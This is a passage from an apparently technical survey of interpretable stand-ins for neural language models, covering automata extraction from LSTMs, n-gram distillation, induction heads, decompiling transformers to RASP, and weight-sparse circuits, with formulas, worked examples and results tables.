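If these rows contain only zeros, the automaton's weights vanish as soon as it reads the word in one of those states. Spreading the weight evenly over all states avoids this but throws away everything the automaton had worked out so far. Wei and colleagues instead borrow from similar states. If $C_\sigma[k,j]$ is the number of times that word $\sigma$ led from state $k$ to state $j$, and $M[i,k]$ is the distance between the label probabilities of states $i$ and $k$, they fill a missing row $i$ with

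$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \beta\, \frac{\sum_k e^{-M[i,k]}\, C_\sigma[k,j]}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-M[i,k]}\, C_\sigma[k,l]} + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[i=j]$$

If a word was never seen in state $i$, a share $\beta$ of the weight follows the transitions borrowed from other states and the rest stays in state $i$. In the paper's example with three states, a word led from state 1 to itself once and to state 2 three times, and from state 2 to each of these states once, but was never seen in state 3. If state 1 counts twice as much as state 2 because it is more similar to state 3, the borrowed counts are $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$ for transitions to state 1 and $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$ for transitions to state 2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the new row for state 3 gives weights of 0.15 to state 1, 0.35 to state 2 and 0.5 to state 3.

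### How quickly the earlier words fade

Wei and colleagues also wanted the automaton to retain more of the earlier context. They gave it a fixed probability $\alpha$ of staying where it is at every word, whether or not the row is missing. If $d_i$ is the distribution of weight over the states after word $i$, and $Z_i = d_{i-1}E_{w_i}$ is where the word's own matrix would have moved it, then

$$d_i = \alpha\, d_{i-1} + (1-\alpha)\, Z_i$$

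Substituting the same formula for $d_{i-1}$, and so on back to the start, shows that the decision made $d$ words ago keeps a share of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\alpha^{d}$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value used for the news titles, the latest decision gets 60% of the weight, the one before it 24%, and the one before that 9.6%. A decision five words back gets $0.6 \times 0.4^5$, or about 0.6%. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for the comments, it gets about 0.03%.

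This formula covers only the information that staying put preserves directly. The matrices can also carry information forward, because each $Z_i$ depends on the previous state. The automaton for "000" has no stay-put probability, yet its state permanently records that the sequence has occurred. Adding a stay-put probability of $\alpha = 0.4$ would damage it, because only $0.6^3$, or about 22%, of the weight would reach the rejecting state after three 0s. Staying put suits tasks in which each word slightly shifts an overall impression, but not tasks that depend on the exact sequence.

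Wei and colleagues also generated extra texts by replacing some words with close synonyms and others with a marker for an unknown word, so that the LSTM's behaviour on rare words showed up more often. Agreement with the LSTM on new texts, in per cent, rose with each repair:

| Automaton | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows contain zeros | 26 | 57 |
| Missing rows spread evenly | 60 | 86 |
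| Missing rows borrowed from similar states | 80 | 91 |
| Borrowed rows, with staying put | 82 | 92 |
| Borrowed rows, staying put and extra texts | 84 | 94 |

Missing rows were by far the largest problem. The stay-put probability added 11 points on the news titles when the missing rows were spread evenly, but it looks minor here, probably because borrowing already keeps the automaton in the same state much of the time. Wei and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3, so 70% of the weight in a missing row stays on the current state. Together with $\alpha = 0.4$, this raises the share that stays to at least $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 82\%$. The automaton therefore mostly ignores a rare word in any state where it was never observed, and would match the LSTM poorly if that word decides the label.

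A person can trace one prediction through such an automaton but could never inspect all of it, because its twenty thousand matrices, with 1,600 entries each, contain over 32 million numbers. Most of these numbers come from the filling formula rather than from observations. Zhang and colleagues cite the difficulty of inspecting such automata as a reason to prefer ordinary ones.

Large vocabularies are also an obstacle in theory. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the first formal reduction of next-word prediction transformers to weighted automata. It also identifies a computational barrier at realistic vocabulary sizes and offers this as a reason nobody has yet verified a practical language model this way.

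### Larger alphabets

An automaton needs fewer transitions if each one covers many symbols. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with intervals, so that one transition can apply to "any number from 0 to 10". Their lattice automata can therefore read sequences of decimal numbers, even though the alphabet is infinite. The user first divides the possible inputs into classes. The algorithm then builds a prefix tree in which numbers of the same class share a transition, widens the interval whenever a new number falls outside it, and merges states using the same two tests as Merrill and Tsilivis. If the network accepts one sequence and rejects another whose numbers belong to the same classes in the same order, the classes are too coarse.

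Slimi and colleagues tested this on simple recurrent networks trained on the Tomita languages, and on new versions in which any number from 0 to 10 stands for one symbol and any negative number down to −10 stands for the other. The automata had at most four states and agreed with the networks on 100% of test sequences for all seven languages in both versions. However, once the numbers are sorted into the right two classes, the new languages are no harder than the old ones. Applying this to text would require finding classes of words that the network treats alike in every context, and these experiments don't show whether such classes exist.

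### Nested structure

To check that brackets balance, a finite automaton needs an extra state for each level of nesting, so any given automaton fails beyond some depth. Copying needs even more states, one for every string that might have to be repeated. A tree automaton avoids the depth limit on brackets by working on a tree instead of a string. Each opening bracket has two branches, one for what is inside the pair and one for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. The automaton starts at the leaves and gives each node a state that depends only on the states of its branches, so the same few states work at any depth.

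da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, adapted a version of L* for trees so that it needs only the network's answers. An earlier method, VPL*, answered equivalence queries by searching a recurrent network's hidden states, which ruled out transformers. They replace that search with random trees. Before approving the $i$-th proposal, the method must find no disagreement on

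$$n_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right)$$

of them. This keeps the risk of ever approving an automaton that is wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of such trees below $\delta$. With both set to 5%, as in their transformer experiment, the first proposal has to pass 74 trees.

Da Silva and Yovine also changed which strings the method tries. VPL* ran the network only on balanced strings and assumed that it rejected all others. Under this assumption, the method extracted a two-state automaton with the correct grammar from a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on unbalanced strings, it accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 queries. About half of the accepted strings had too many opening brackets, and the rest had too many closing ones. The automaton extracted using these answers had 53 states.

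On balanced strings, the grammars from the two automata agreed in every case tested, so a test limited to such strings would have given both a perfect score. The algorithm chose which unbalanced strings to try, so the 79% acceptance rate is not an estimate for unbalanced strings in general. The rate also comes from a single transformer, and a second one, which could attend only to earlier symbols, rejected every non-empty string in the sample. Still, one accepted string with unbalanced brackets is enough to prove that the two-state automaton is not an exact copy. Adriaensen and Maene found a related gap in transformers trained only on valid strings, which did not learn the state that permanently rejects a string once it has broken a rule.

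## N-gram students of next-word predictors

An n-gram model needs no clustering or queries to find its states, so fitting one to a next-word predictor mostly means setting its probabilities. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes n-gram models as the simplest next-word predictors whose probabilities a person can compute exactly and inspect, but not as realistic stand-ins for transformers. How well they copy a neural teacher depends partly on which text the n-grams are counted in. Researchers have used text generated by the teacher, its training data, and its current input.

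### Counts and backoff

In the sentence "the dog saw the cat and the dog barked", the word "the" occurs three times, followed twice by "dog" and once by "cat". A model with $n=2$, which uses only the last word, therefore gives "dog" a probability of 2/3 after "the", and "cat" 1/3. A model with $n=3$ uses the last two words. After "saw the" it gives "cat" a probability of 1, because that pair occurs once and "cat" follows it.

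The pair "barked the" never occurs, so the model with $n=3$ has no counts for it. The model backs off by dropping the oldest word and using the counts for "the", which make "dog" the most likely next word. If the remaining word were also new, the model would use the overall word frequencies, in which "the" is three of the nine words.

This simple version still gives "dog" a probability of zero after "saw the". Katz backoff, a standard refinement, takes some probability from the words that followed a context and gives it to the words that didn't, in proportion to their probabilities after the shorter context. If the probability of "cat" after "saw the" falls to 0.7, the other 0.3 goes to "dog", the only other word that followed "the".

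There need not be a fixed limit on the length of the context. Barez and colleagues give the formula for a model that always uses the longest match in the data:

$$P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-n+1} \dots w_{i-1})}$$

with $n$ as large as possible while the denominator is above zero. Liu and Min (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such a model from 5 trillion tokens. A table of all the counts would be far too expensive, so they index the text itself and count sequences on request, which takes milliseconds. The model's top prediction is right for 47% of tokens. It has no teacher, but it shows how far counting alone can go.

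### Distilling a neural network into an n-gram model

Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, fit an n-gram model to a neural teacher as follows:

1. Choose which n-grams the student will list. This fixes its contexts and determines which words get a probability of their own after each one. Backoff covers the rest.
2. Let the teacher generate millions of sentences by drawing each word from its own probabilities.
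3. At every position in these sentences, find the student's context and add the teacher's probabilities for all possible next words to that context's running totals.
4. Choose the student's probabilities so as to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$.

The totals in step 3 are expected counts. Chen, Suresh and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models*, explain them with the phrase "New York". Suppose "New" occurs three times in the generated text and the teacher's probabilities for "York" at those places are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, depending on the earlier words. The expected count of "New York" is 1.5, whatever words the teacher actually drew next. Without backoff, step 4 is then a simple division:

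$$q(x \mid s) = \frac{c(x,s)}{\sum_{x'} c(x',s)}, \qquad c(x,s) = \sum_{i:\ \text{context at } i \text{ is } s} p(x \mid \text{all words before } i)$$

The student gives "York" a probability of $1.5/3 = 0.5$ after every "New". This is the closest possible match to the teacher for a student whose only context is "New", but it is far from the teacher's probability at two of the three places.

Backoff makes step 4 harder because many longer contexts share the probabilities of a shorter one, so changing a shared probability affects all of them. Suresh and colleagues solve this with an iterative algorithm that is guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the best solution. To check the method, they applied it to a source that was itself an n-gram model, and the copy's performance approached the original's as they drew more samples.

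Their main teacher was an LSTM trained on 132 million words of English broadcast news. They report perplexity on new text, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next word. A model that always hesitated between 60 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 60, so lower is better. The LSTM had a perplexity of 60.5. The students, each limited to 2 million n-grams of up to three words, did far worse:

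| N-gram model | English news | Polish parliamentary text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the data | 144.4 | 185.5 |
| Trained on text sampled from the LSTM | 151.8 | 189.3 |
| Distilled, listing n-grams from the training data | 140.8 | 181.4 |
| Distilled, listing n-grams from the sampled text | 143.9 | 177.0 |

Distillation beats direct training, but on the English text it closes only about 3% of the log-perplexity gap to the LSTM. The expected counts matter, since an n-gram model trained in the ordinary way on the LSTM's sentences did worse than one trained on the real data, even with 32 million sentences. On Polish, choosing the n-grams from the sampled text worked better than choosing them from the training data. The Polish training corpus had only 13 million words, so the LSTM may have produced useful sequences that were missing from it.

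Suresh and colleagues then asked how much a better fitting method could help. They fitted the same list of English n-grams to the test text itself and got a perplexity of 121.1, which is the lowest any method can reach with that list if their algorithm found the true minimum. More than four-fifths of the remaining gap to the LSTM, again in log-perplexity, therefore comes from the student's limited structure. When they instead listed the three-word sequences of the test text, 11 million n-grams in all, and took the probabilities from the LSTM, perplexity dropped to 81. This number may be too favourable because the list was made from the text that the model had to predict, and the algorithm divides the probability equally among the listed options when a context never comes up in the sampled sentences.

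Perplexity on real text measures accuracy, not how often the students chose the same word as the LSTM. The results still show that such a student is a poor replacement for the teacher unless the teacher is too slow to use. This is the case on phone keyboards, which must respond to a key press within about 20 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues trained an LSTM across many phones, so that nobody's typing left the device, and distilled it into n-gram models for the keyboard. In live tests on tens of millions of users, these models predicted the next word correctly about 10.5% of the time in American English and 9.7% in Brazilian Portuguese. The baseline n-gram models, trained directly on centrally stored logs, scored 10.03% and 8.55%. The two kinds of model learned from different data, so distillation may not account for the whole improvement.

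### Rules that keep, drop or marginalize words

The students above always use the last few words, whether or not these are the informative ones. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, allows more freedom. A rule treats each of the last few tokens in one of three ways. It can keep the token, drop it as if it were not there, or marginalize it, which means accepting any token in its place. The rule then looks up the resulting pattern in the teacher's training data and counts what comes next:

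$$R(t) = \frac{\text{occurrences of the pattern followed by } t}{\text{occurrences of the pattern followed by anything}}$$

Nguyen loosely bases the three options on what attention can do with a token: attend to it, ignore it, or treat it as interchangeable with others.

In one of Nguyen's examples the context is "the tired dog". Suppose that only "slept", "barked" and "ran" can follow and that the teacher gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. With invented counts, three of the possible rules might look like this:

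| Treatment of "tired" | Pattern | Counts (slept, barked, ran) | Probabilities | Variational distance from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | the tired dog | 3, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Drop | the dog | 10, 50, 40 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Marginalize | the ___ dog | 16, 14, 10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 |

The exact phrase is too rare to give reliable counts. Dropping "tired" gives plenty of counts, but they cover dogs in general. Marginalizing "tired" collects sentences about dogs with some adjective, which comes closest to the teacher's predictions in this example.

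The number of distinct rules grows quickly with context length, from 2 with one token to 34 with four and 233 with six. At each position, Nguyen tries every rule and selects the one whose probabilities are closest to the teacher's by variational distance. The score is the share of positions where the selected rule and the teacher have the same top token.

The main teacher was a transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Top-1 agreement on about 22,000 tokens from 100 new stories was, in per cent:

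| Rules to choose from | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, drop or marginalize | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Keep or drop | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Last few tokens, any length | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| One backoff rule, no choice | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |

For a transformer with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the full set of rules reached 65.0% with seven tokens of context. When Nguyen instead selected rules by the largest gap in probability for any single token, the figure rose to 68% on Wikipedia and 79% on TinyStories. The backoff rule stayed near 44% on Wikipedia even when it could use more than three tokens. Longer matches often have very few occurrences, so what followed them may have been chance.

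Two of Nguyen's examples show what the selected rules look like. After "Roxy loved to" in a story, both the transformer and the selected rule predict "play". The rule keeps the full stop before the name, marginalizes "Roxy" and keeps "loved to", so it counts what follows "loved to" whatever token starts the sentence. A little later, after "She", the transformer predicts "would", but even the nearest rule predicts "climb". That rule matches "loved to climb" followed by any token and then "She".

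### Why 78% is not the fidelity of a student

Selecting the best rule requires the teacher's answer. Someone who has only the text doesn't know which of the hundreds of rules to apply, so the 78% describes the teacher's predictions and does not measure a student that could run without the teacher. Nguyen likewise calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because the method doesn't predict when each one applies.

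The last two rows of the table show how much this matters, because they use the same counts and differ only in how they choose the match length. The backoff rule uses the longest match, while the row above it uses whichever length gives the prediction closest to the teacher's, which raises agreement from 56.7% to 65.6%. The other rules add another 12.4 points, partly because they use the context better and partly because there are more of them to choose from.

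With enough rules, agreement is uninformative, because, as Nguyen points out, a set containing "always predict *cat*", "always predict *dog*" and so on for the whole vocabulary would agree with any teacher 100% of the time. Such rules would be far from the teacher's probabilities whenever it divided them among several words, so Nguyen also reports the average variational distance between the teacher and the nearest rule. With seven tokens of context on TinyStories, this distance is 0.274 for the full set and 0.466 for backoff. This rules out the trivial case, but adding rules can never increase the distance to the nearest one, so some of the improvement is still automatic. A control could show how much, for example by letting the same number of rules draw on a different context. The match is also not especially close, since on average the best rule puts more than a quarter of the probability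 on different tokens from the teacher.

A student can agree with its teacher more often than the teacher is right, so the transformer's 69.6% accuracy at predicting the actual next token doesn't support Nguyen's description of 78% agreement as remarkably high. The backoff rule is the only entry in the table that works without the teacher, and it disagrees with the transformer on 43% of tokens, even in stories written for small children.

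### Predictions that stay the same across training runs

To use a student, we would need some way to tell when its rules are likely to fit. Nguyen found one by training the same transformer five times, with the data in a different order each time. For about 6,000 seven-token contexts, Nguyen measured how much the five runs' predictions differed from one another and their average distance from the best ordinary n-gram rule, which this time had to be the same for all five runs.

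When the five transformers agreed with one another, some rule usually fitted their predictions well. This is expected for common contexts, because every run sees them often and learns what follows them. But it was also true of rare contexts, for which the best rule often used only the last few tokens. The frequency of a context was less useful than agreement for predicting how well a rule would fit. Among contexts that occurred just once, some predictions were close to the full seven-token rule and others had almost nothing in common with it. The results on Wikipedia were nearly identical.

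If five transformers predict different things, no single rule can be close to all of them. These predictions depend on accidents such as the order of the data, so a student based on statistics of the data can't reproduce them. Stability doesn't identify the right rule, though, and checking it requires training several copies of the teacher, which is impractical for a large model.

### One formula for all predictions

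In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoid the problem of selection by using the same formula for every prediction. The formula estimates the teacher's log-probability for a word as a constant plus a weighted sum of the log of the word's overall frequency, the log of its probability after the previous four words, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. They fitted the weights separately for each of 1,418 language-model checkpoints saved at different points in training. The models ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and included two non-transformer architectures.

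The fit was best early in training, with an $R^2$ between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. The models had learned little by then and relied mainly on word frequency, which made them easy to copy. The fit later declined, most for the largest models, but apart from the very first steps $R^2$ never fell below 0.5. The formula fit new words almost equally well.

In both studies, teachers first resemble short n-grams and then longer ones. The studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size: Nguyen's agreement hardly changed between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters (77.9% and 78.2% on TinyStories), whereas Michaelov and colleagues' formula fits large models worse. Their largest model is much bigger than Nguyen's, and Nguyen's selection of a rule after the fact may also hide a growing difference that a fixed formula would reveal. Michaelov and colleagues' test is also lenient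 because every test word comes from a single sentence, so it can't measure how much the formula would miss when a prediction depends on something a page earlier.

### Searching the current text

Counts from training data do not help predict a name that first appears in the current text. If a story introduces a Captain Brindlewick, a transformer can complete the name the next time "Captain" appears. It can do this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed. An n-gram student can imitate this by counting n-grams within the current text.

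Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, compared transformers with such students on artificial languages. Each problem consisted of 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated automaton that the model had not met in training, so everything it could learn about that particular language was in the text itself. The average variational distances from a 12-layer transformer's predictions, over the first 100 symbols, were:

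| Compared with the transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of n-gram counts | 0.16 |
| n-gram model with $n=3$ | 0.21 |
| Automaton inferred from the same text | 0.31 |
| True probabilities of the language | 0.36 |

Although an automaton had produced the strings, the transformer behaved more like an n-gram model than like an automaton. Comparing it with the true probabilities is slightly unfair, since nobody could infer them from so little text, but the automaton in the third row had the same information as the transformer. A two-layer transformer was closest to a model with $n=2$, at 0.20. The researchers also found a likely mechanism in an eight-layer transformer, where two heads attended to the previous symbol and a later head attended to whatever had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols.

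The learned combination matches the transformer most closely, even though Akyürek and colleagues trained it to predict the strings, not to copy the transformer. It is also harder to interpret. It uses a small neural network to combine the next-symbol frequencies after the last two symbols, after the last one and overall.

For ordinary text, *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) added a hand-built induction head to an n-gram model of a large corpus. The 2025 version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, searches the current text for both exact and fuzzy matches, so "the doctor said" might match an earlier "the physician said". A reader can see which passage the model matched and which word it copied. But the fuzzy matching relies on a small transformer distilled from a large language model,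 so that part remains opaque. Kim and colleagues evaluate how well the model predicts text, but not its fidelity to any particular teacher.

### Induction heads as smoothed n-gram models

An exact-match search is a simplification of what induction heads do. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer transformer can also count partial matches, and give them less weight. First-layer heads copy the preceding $k$ symbols to each position. A second-layer head then compares the current context with every earlier one, and each earlier position $s$ adds a weight to the symbol $x_s$ that occurred there:

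$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbb{1}[\text{the } r\text{-th symbol back matches}]\Big), \qquad P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} w_s}{\sum_s w_s}$$

For example, take the text "A B C B A A B" with $k=2$, and suppose each matching symbol multiplies the weight by 4. The current context is "A B".

| Earlier context | Next symbol | What matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | C | both symbols | 16 |
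| B C | B | nothing | 1 |
| C B | A | the more recent symbol | 4 |
| B A | A | nothing | 1 |
| A A | B | the older symbol | 4 |

C gets $16/26$, or 62%, and A and B get 19% each. A student that counted only exact matches would give C 100%, and the head approaches that student as the $\beta_r$ grow. If "A B" had not occurred before, the partial matches would decide the prediction, so the head backs off without a separate rule. Unlike Katz backoff, it also uses matches that skip the most recent symbol.

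Many transformers put a special token at the start of every text. D'Angelo and colleagues show that the attention head can give this token a fixed weight and spread that weight evenly over the vocabulary. This has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count, an old form of smoothing.

They tested the theory on sequences of five symbols in which each symbol depended on the previous two. Trained transformers, including standard ones, developed the predicted attention patterns. When contexts with the same last symbol tended to have similar continuations, the formula matched the trained transformers' performance with only two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The transformers gave more weight to the more recent symbol, which makes sense for such sequences. Both were scored against the true probabilities rather than against each other, so the attention patterns, more than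 the scores, suggest that the formula and the transformers work in the same way.

Two numbers are easy to read, but they describe one mechanism in a tiny artificial world. In ordinary text, the formula would still depend on literal repetition. It can complete Captain Brindlewick's name by copying an earlier mention, but it has no earlier passage to copy for the plural "were" in Jurafsky and Martin's sentence about the flights that the airline was canceling. The verb's form depends on the subject, and neither longer n-grams nor a search of the text represents what a subject is.

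## Programs and sparse networks derived from a transformer's weights

An n-gram student gets its probabilities from text or from the teacher's outputs, so even a close match is weak evidence that the two compute their answers in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, transformers implementing six different algorithms for the same task all exceeded 96% accuracy. Researchers can instead derive a student from the teacher's weights. They start with everything the teacher computes and remove or simplify parts until a person can follow the rest, which may be a short program or a few network connections.

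### RASP, a programming language for attention

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who also adapted L* to recurrent networks, introduced it in 2021. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect called D-RASP with four main operations:

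- `select` scores how well each position up to the current one matches it, as queries and keys do.
- `aggregate` turns these scores into weights with a softmax and averages a variable over the positions, as an attention head does.
- `element_wise_op` transforms the variables at a single position, as the fully connected layers of a transformer do.
- `project` turns a variable into a score for each possible next token.

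Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the symbol at each position and the position's number. Finding the most frequent symbol in a string takes three lines (in slightly simplified notation):

```
a1 = aggregate(scores = none, values = token)
logits = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

Without scores, all positions get equal weight, so `a1` holds each symbol's share of the string. For "c a b a" these shares are 0.5 for "a" and 0.25 each for "b" and "c", and the program outputs "a".

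Copying a list of numbers without repeats takes two rounds of attention:

```
s1 = select(query = pos, key = pos, match if key = query - 1)
a1 = aggregate(scores = s1, values = token)
s2 = select(query = token, key = a1, match if key = query)
a2 = aggregate(scores = s2, values = token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2))
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and the program has already output 14 and 23. The first two lines store the preceding symbol at each position, so the position of the 6 stores 23. The current symbol is also 23, so `s2` selects that position and `a2` fetches the 6. This is an induction head written as code. (Special cases for the separator and the end of the list are left out.) Huang and colleagues' method extracted these two programs from trained transformers.

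### Rewriting a transformer exactly

A transformer keeps a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, to which every attention head and fully connected layer adds its output. Adding the outputs mixes their contributions, but D-RASP uses a separate variable for each path by which information can reach a layer.

In the first layer there are only two contributions, one from the token and one from the position. Let $x_t$ and $u_t$ be vectors that mark which token is at position $t$ and which position it is, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices that turn them into the transformer's internal vectors. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ then scores position $s$ from position $t$ as

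$$(Ex_t + Pu_t)^\top Q^\top K\,(Ex_s + Pu_s)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which becomes a `select` line. One of them is $x_t^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, x_s$. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every symbol in the vocabulary, so a person can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b", which the original $Q$ and $K$ don't allow because they aren't labeled by symbol.

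The main obstacle is layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector according to how spread out its entries are. Because the scale depends on all the contributions at once, their effects can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues replace this scale with a fixed one. They prove that if this replacement leaves the transformer's behaviour unchanged, the program computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

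The exact program is far too long to read. Each later layer has more variables to combine, and every pair of variables needs its own `select` line in every head. A transformer with one layer and four heads gives 56 lines, and one with four layers and four heads gives 16,201,616.

### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each connection between its parts. They train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original transformer low. They replace whatever a closed gate removes with a constant. For large programs, they close gates on whole groups of lines first, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

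They then try to replace each remaining matrix and function with a simple one from a library, such as "key equals query". If nothing in the library fits, they look for a matrix with few nonzero entries, all whole numbers, or inspect what a function does to sample inputs. For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program each shrank to three lines.

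These changes can alter the program's behaviour, so its fidelity must be measured again. Huang and colleagues use match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and transformer make the same top prediction at every evaluated position. They require at least 90%, which still allows the program to differ from the transformer on up to one input in ten. Match accuracy is stricter than ordinary top-1 agreement. A program that agreed on 99.9% of tokens, with its errors spread at random, would fully match only about 90% of 100-token outputs.

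### Which transformers yield short programs

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or four layers and internal vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. There were 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting, copying and binary addition, and 17 regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages. Training strings had up to 50 symbols. Test strings had up to 150, to see whether the transformers generalized to longer inputs. For each task, the researchers tried many settings and kept the transformer that generalized best:

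| Tasks | Number | Yielded a short program |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, generalized | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages, generalized | 14 | 9 |
| Regular languages, did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

The method worked for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a transformer generalized and for none of the six on which no transformer did. The same difference appeared between models trained on the same task. On counting (given 12 and 16, output the numbers from 12 to 16), two one-layer transformers of the same size, trained at different learning rates, both scored 100% on short strings. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, one scored 94.8% and the other zero, and the method extracted a program only from the first.

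This fits an older conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. But the comparison is somewhat biased against transformers that fail on long strings, because the program has to match their mistakes there too. Huang and colleagues therefore took six transformers that were almost perfect on short strings but bad on long ones, and required a match only on strings of up to 50 symbols. Three of them now yielded programs. For the other three, holding the layer normalization fixed was enough to reduce match accuracy to nearly zero, so their computation is complicated even on short strings.

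Extraction can fail even when a simple description exists. The transformer for Tomita 4, the language of strings without "000", was right on every test string, and an automaton with four states describes the language. The method still failed because the transformer relied on its layer normalization. Successful extraction also tracks generalization less closely when the same design is trained repeatedly. Across eight algorithmic tasks with ten runs each, 56 transformers generalized and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, two transformers yielded programs although none of the ten generalized, and on another, all ten generalized but only seven yielded programs.

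Where the method succeeds, the program can be simpler than an automaton for the same task. For brackets nested up to four deep, an automaton needs a state for each depth. The extracted program has four lines and starts by averaging over all positions, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. The marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the marker's share, and the string may end when the shares of opening and closing brackets are equal. Huang and colleagues worded this rule themselves after feeding sample values into the program's second line, which was extracted from the transformer.

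They do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short program, because its training data are too varied. But parts of one might, since induction heads occur in real language models.

### Training a transformer with few connections

Researchers can also train the network so that there is less to cut away. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight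 in a thousand is nonzero. They also gave the models a full table of which token tends to follow which, in effect an n-gram model with $n=2$, so that the few remaining weights wouldn't have to memorize it.

They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained a set of on-off switches, one per neuron or internal channel, to find the smallest part of the network that could still do the task. They held each switched-off neuron or channel at its average value. The remaining part had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

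The resulting circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense transformer that was equally good at predicting Python code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it finds the opening mark however many words lie in between.
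3. The head copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. If this is how the model works, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model forget the second bracket. The OpenAI team tried this on the full model and it made exactly that mistake. So did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error, two brackets where one was right. (The RASP program for nested brackets also averages, but avoids dilution because its unit of measurement shrinks at the same rate.)

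The researchers used the circuit to find an out-of-distribution input on which the model fails. A student fitted to the model's outputs on ordinary code would probably not have revealed this weakness, since long nested lists are rare in such code.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori also found that searching for a small circuit can produce one the model does not use.

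In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, instead of the usual "he" or "she". Training on stories would not teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task took about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently create new behaviour by switching off many parts of a large network.

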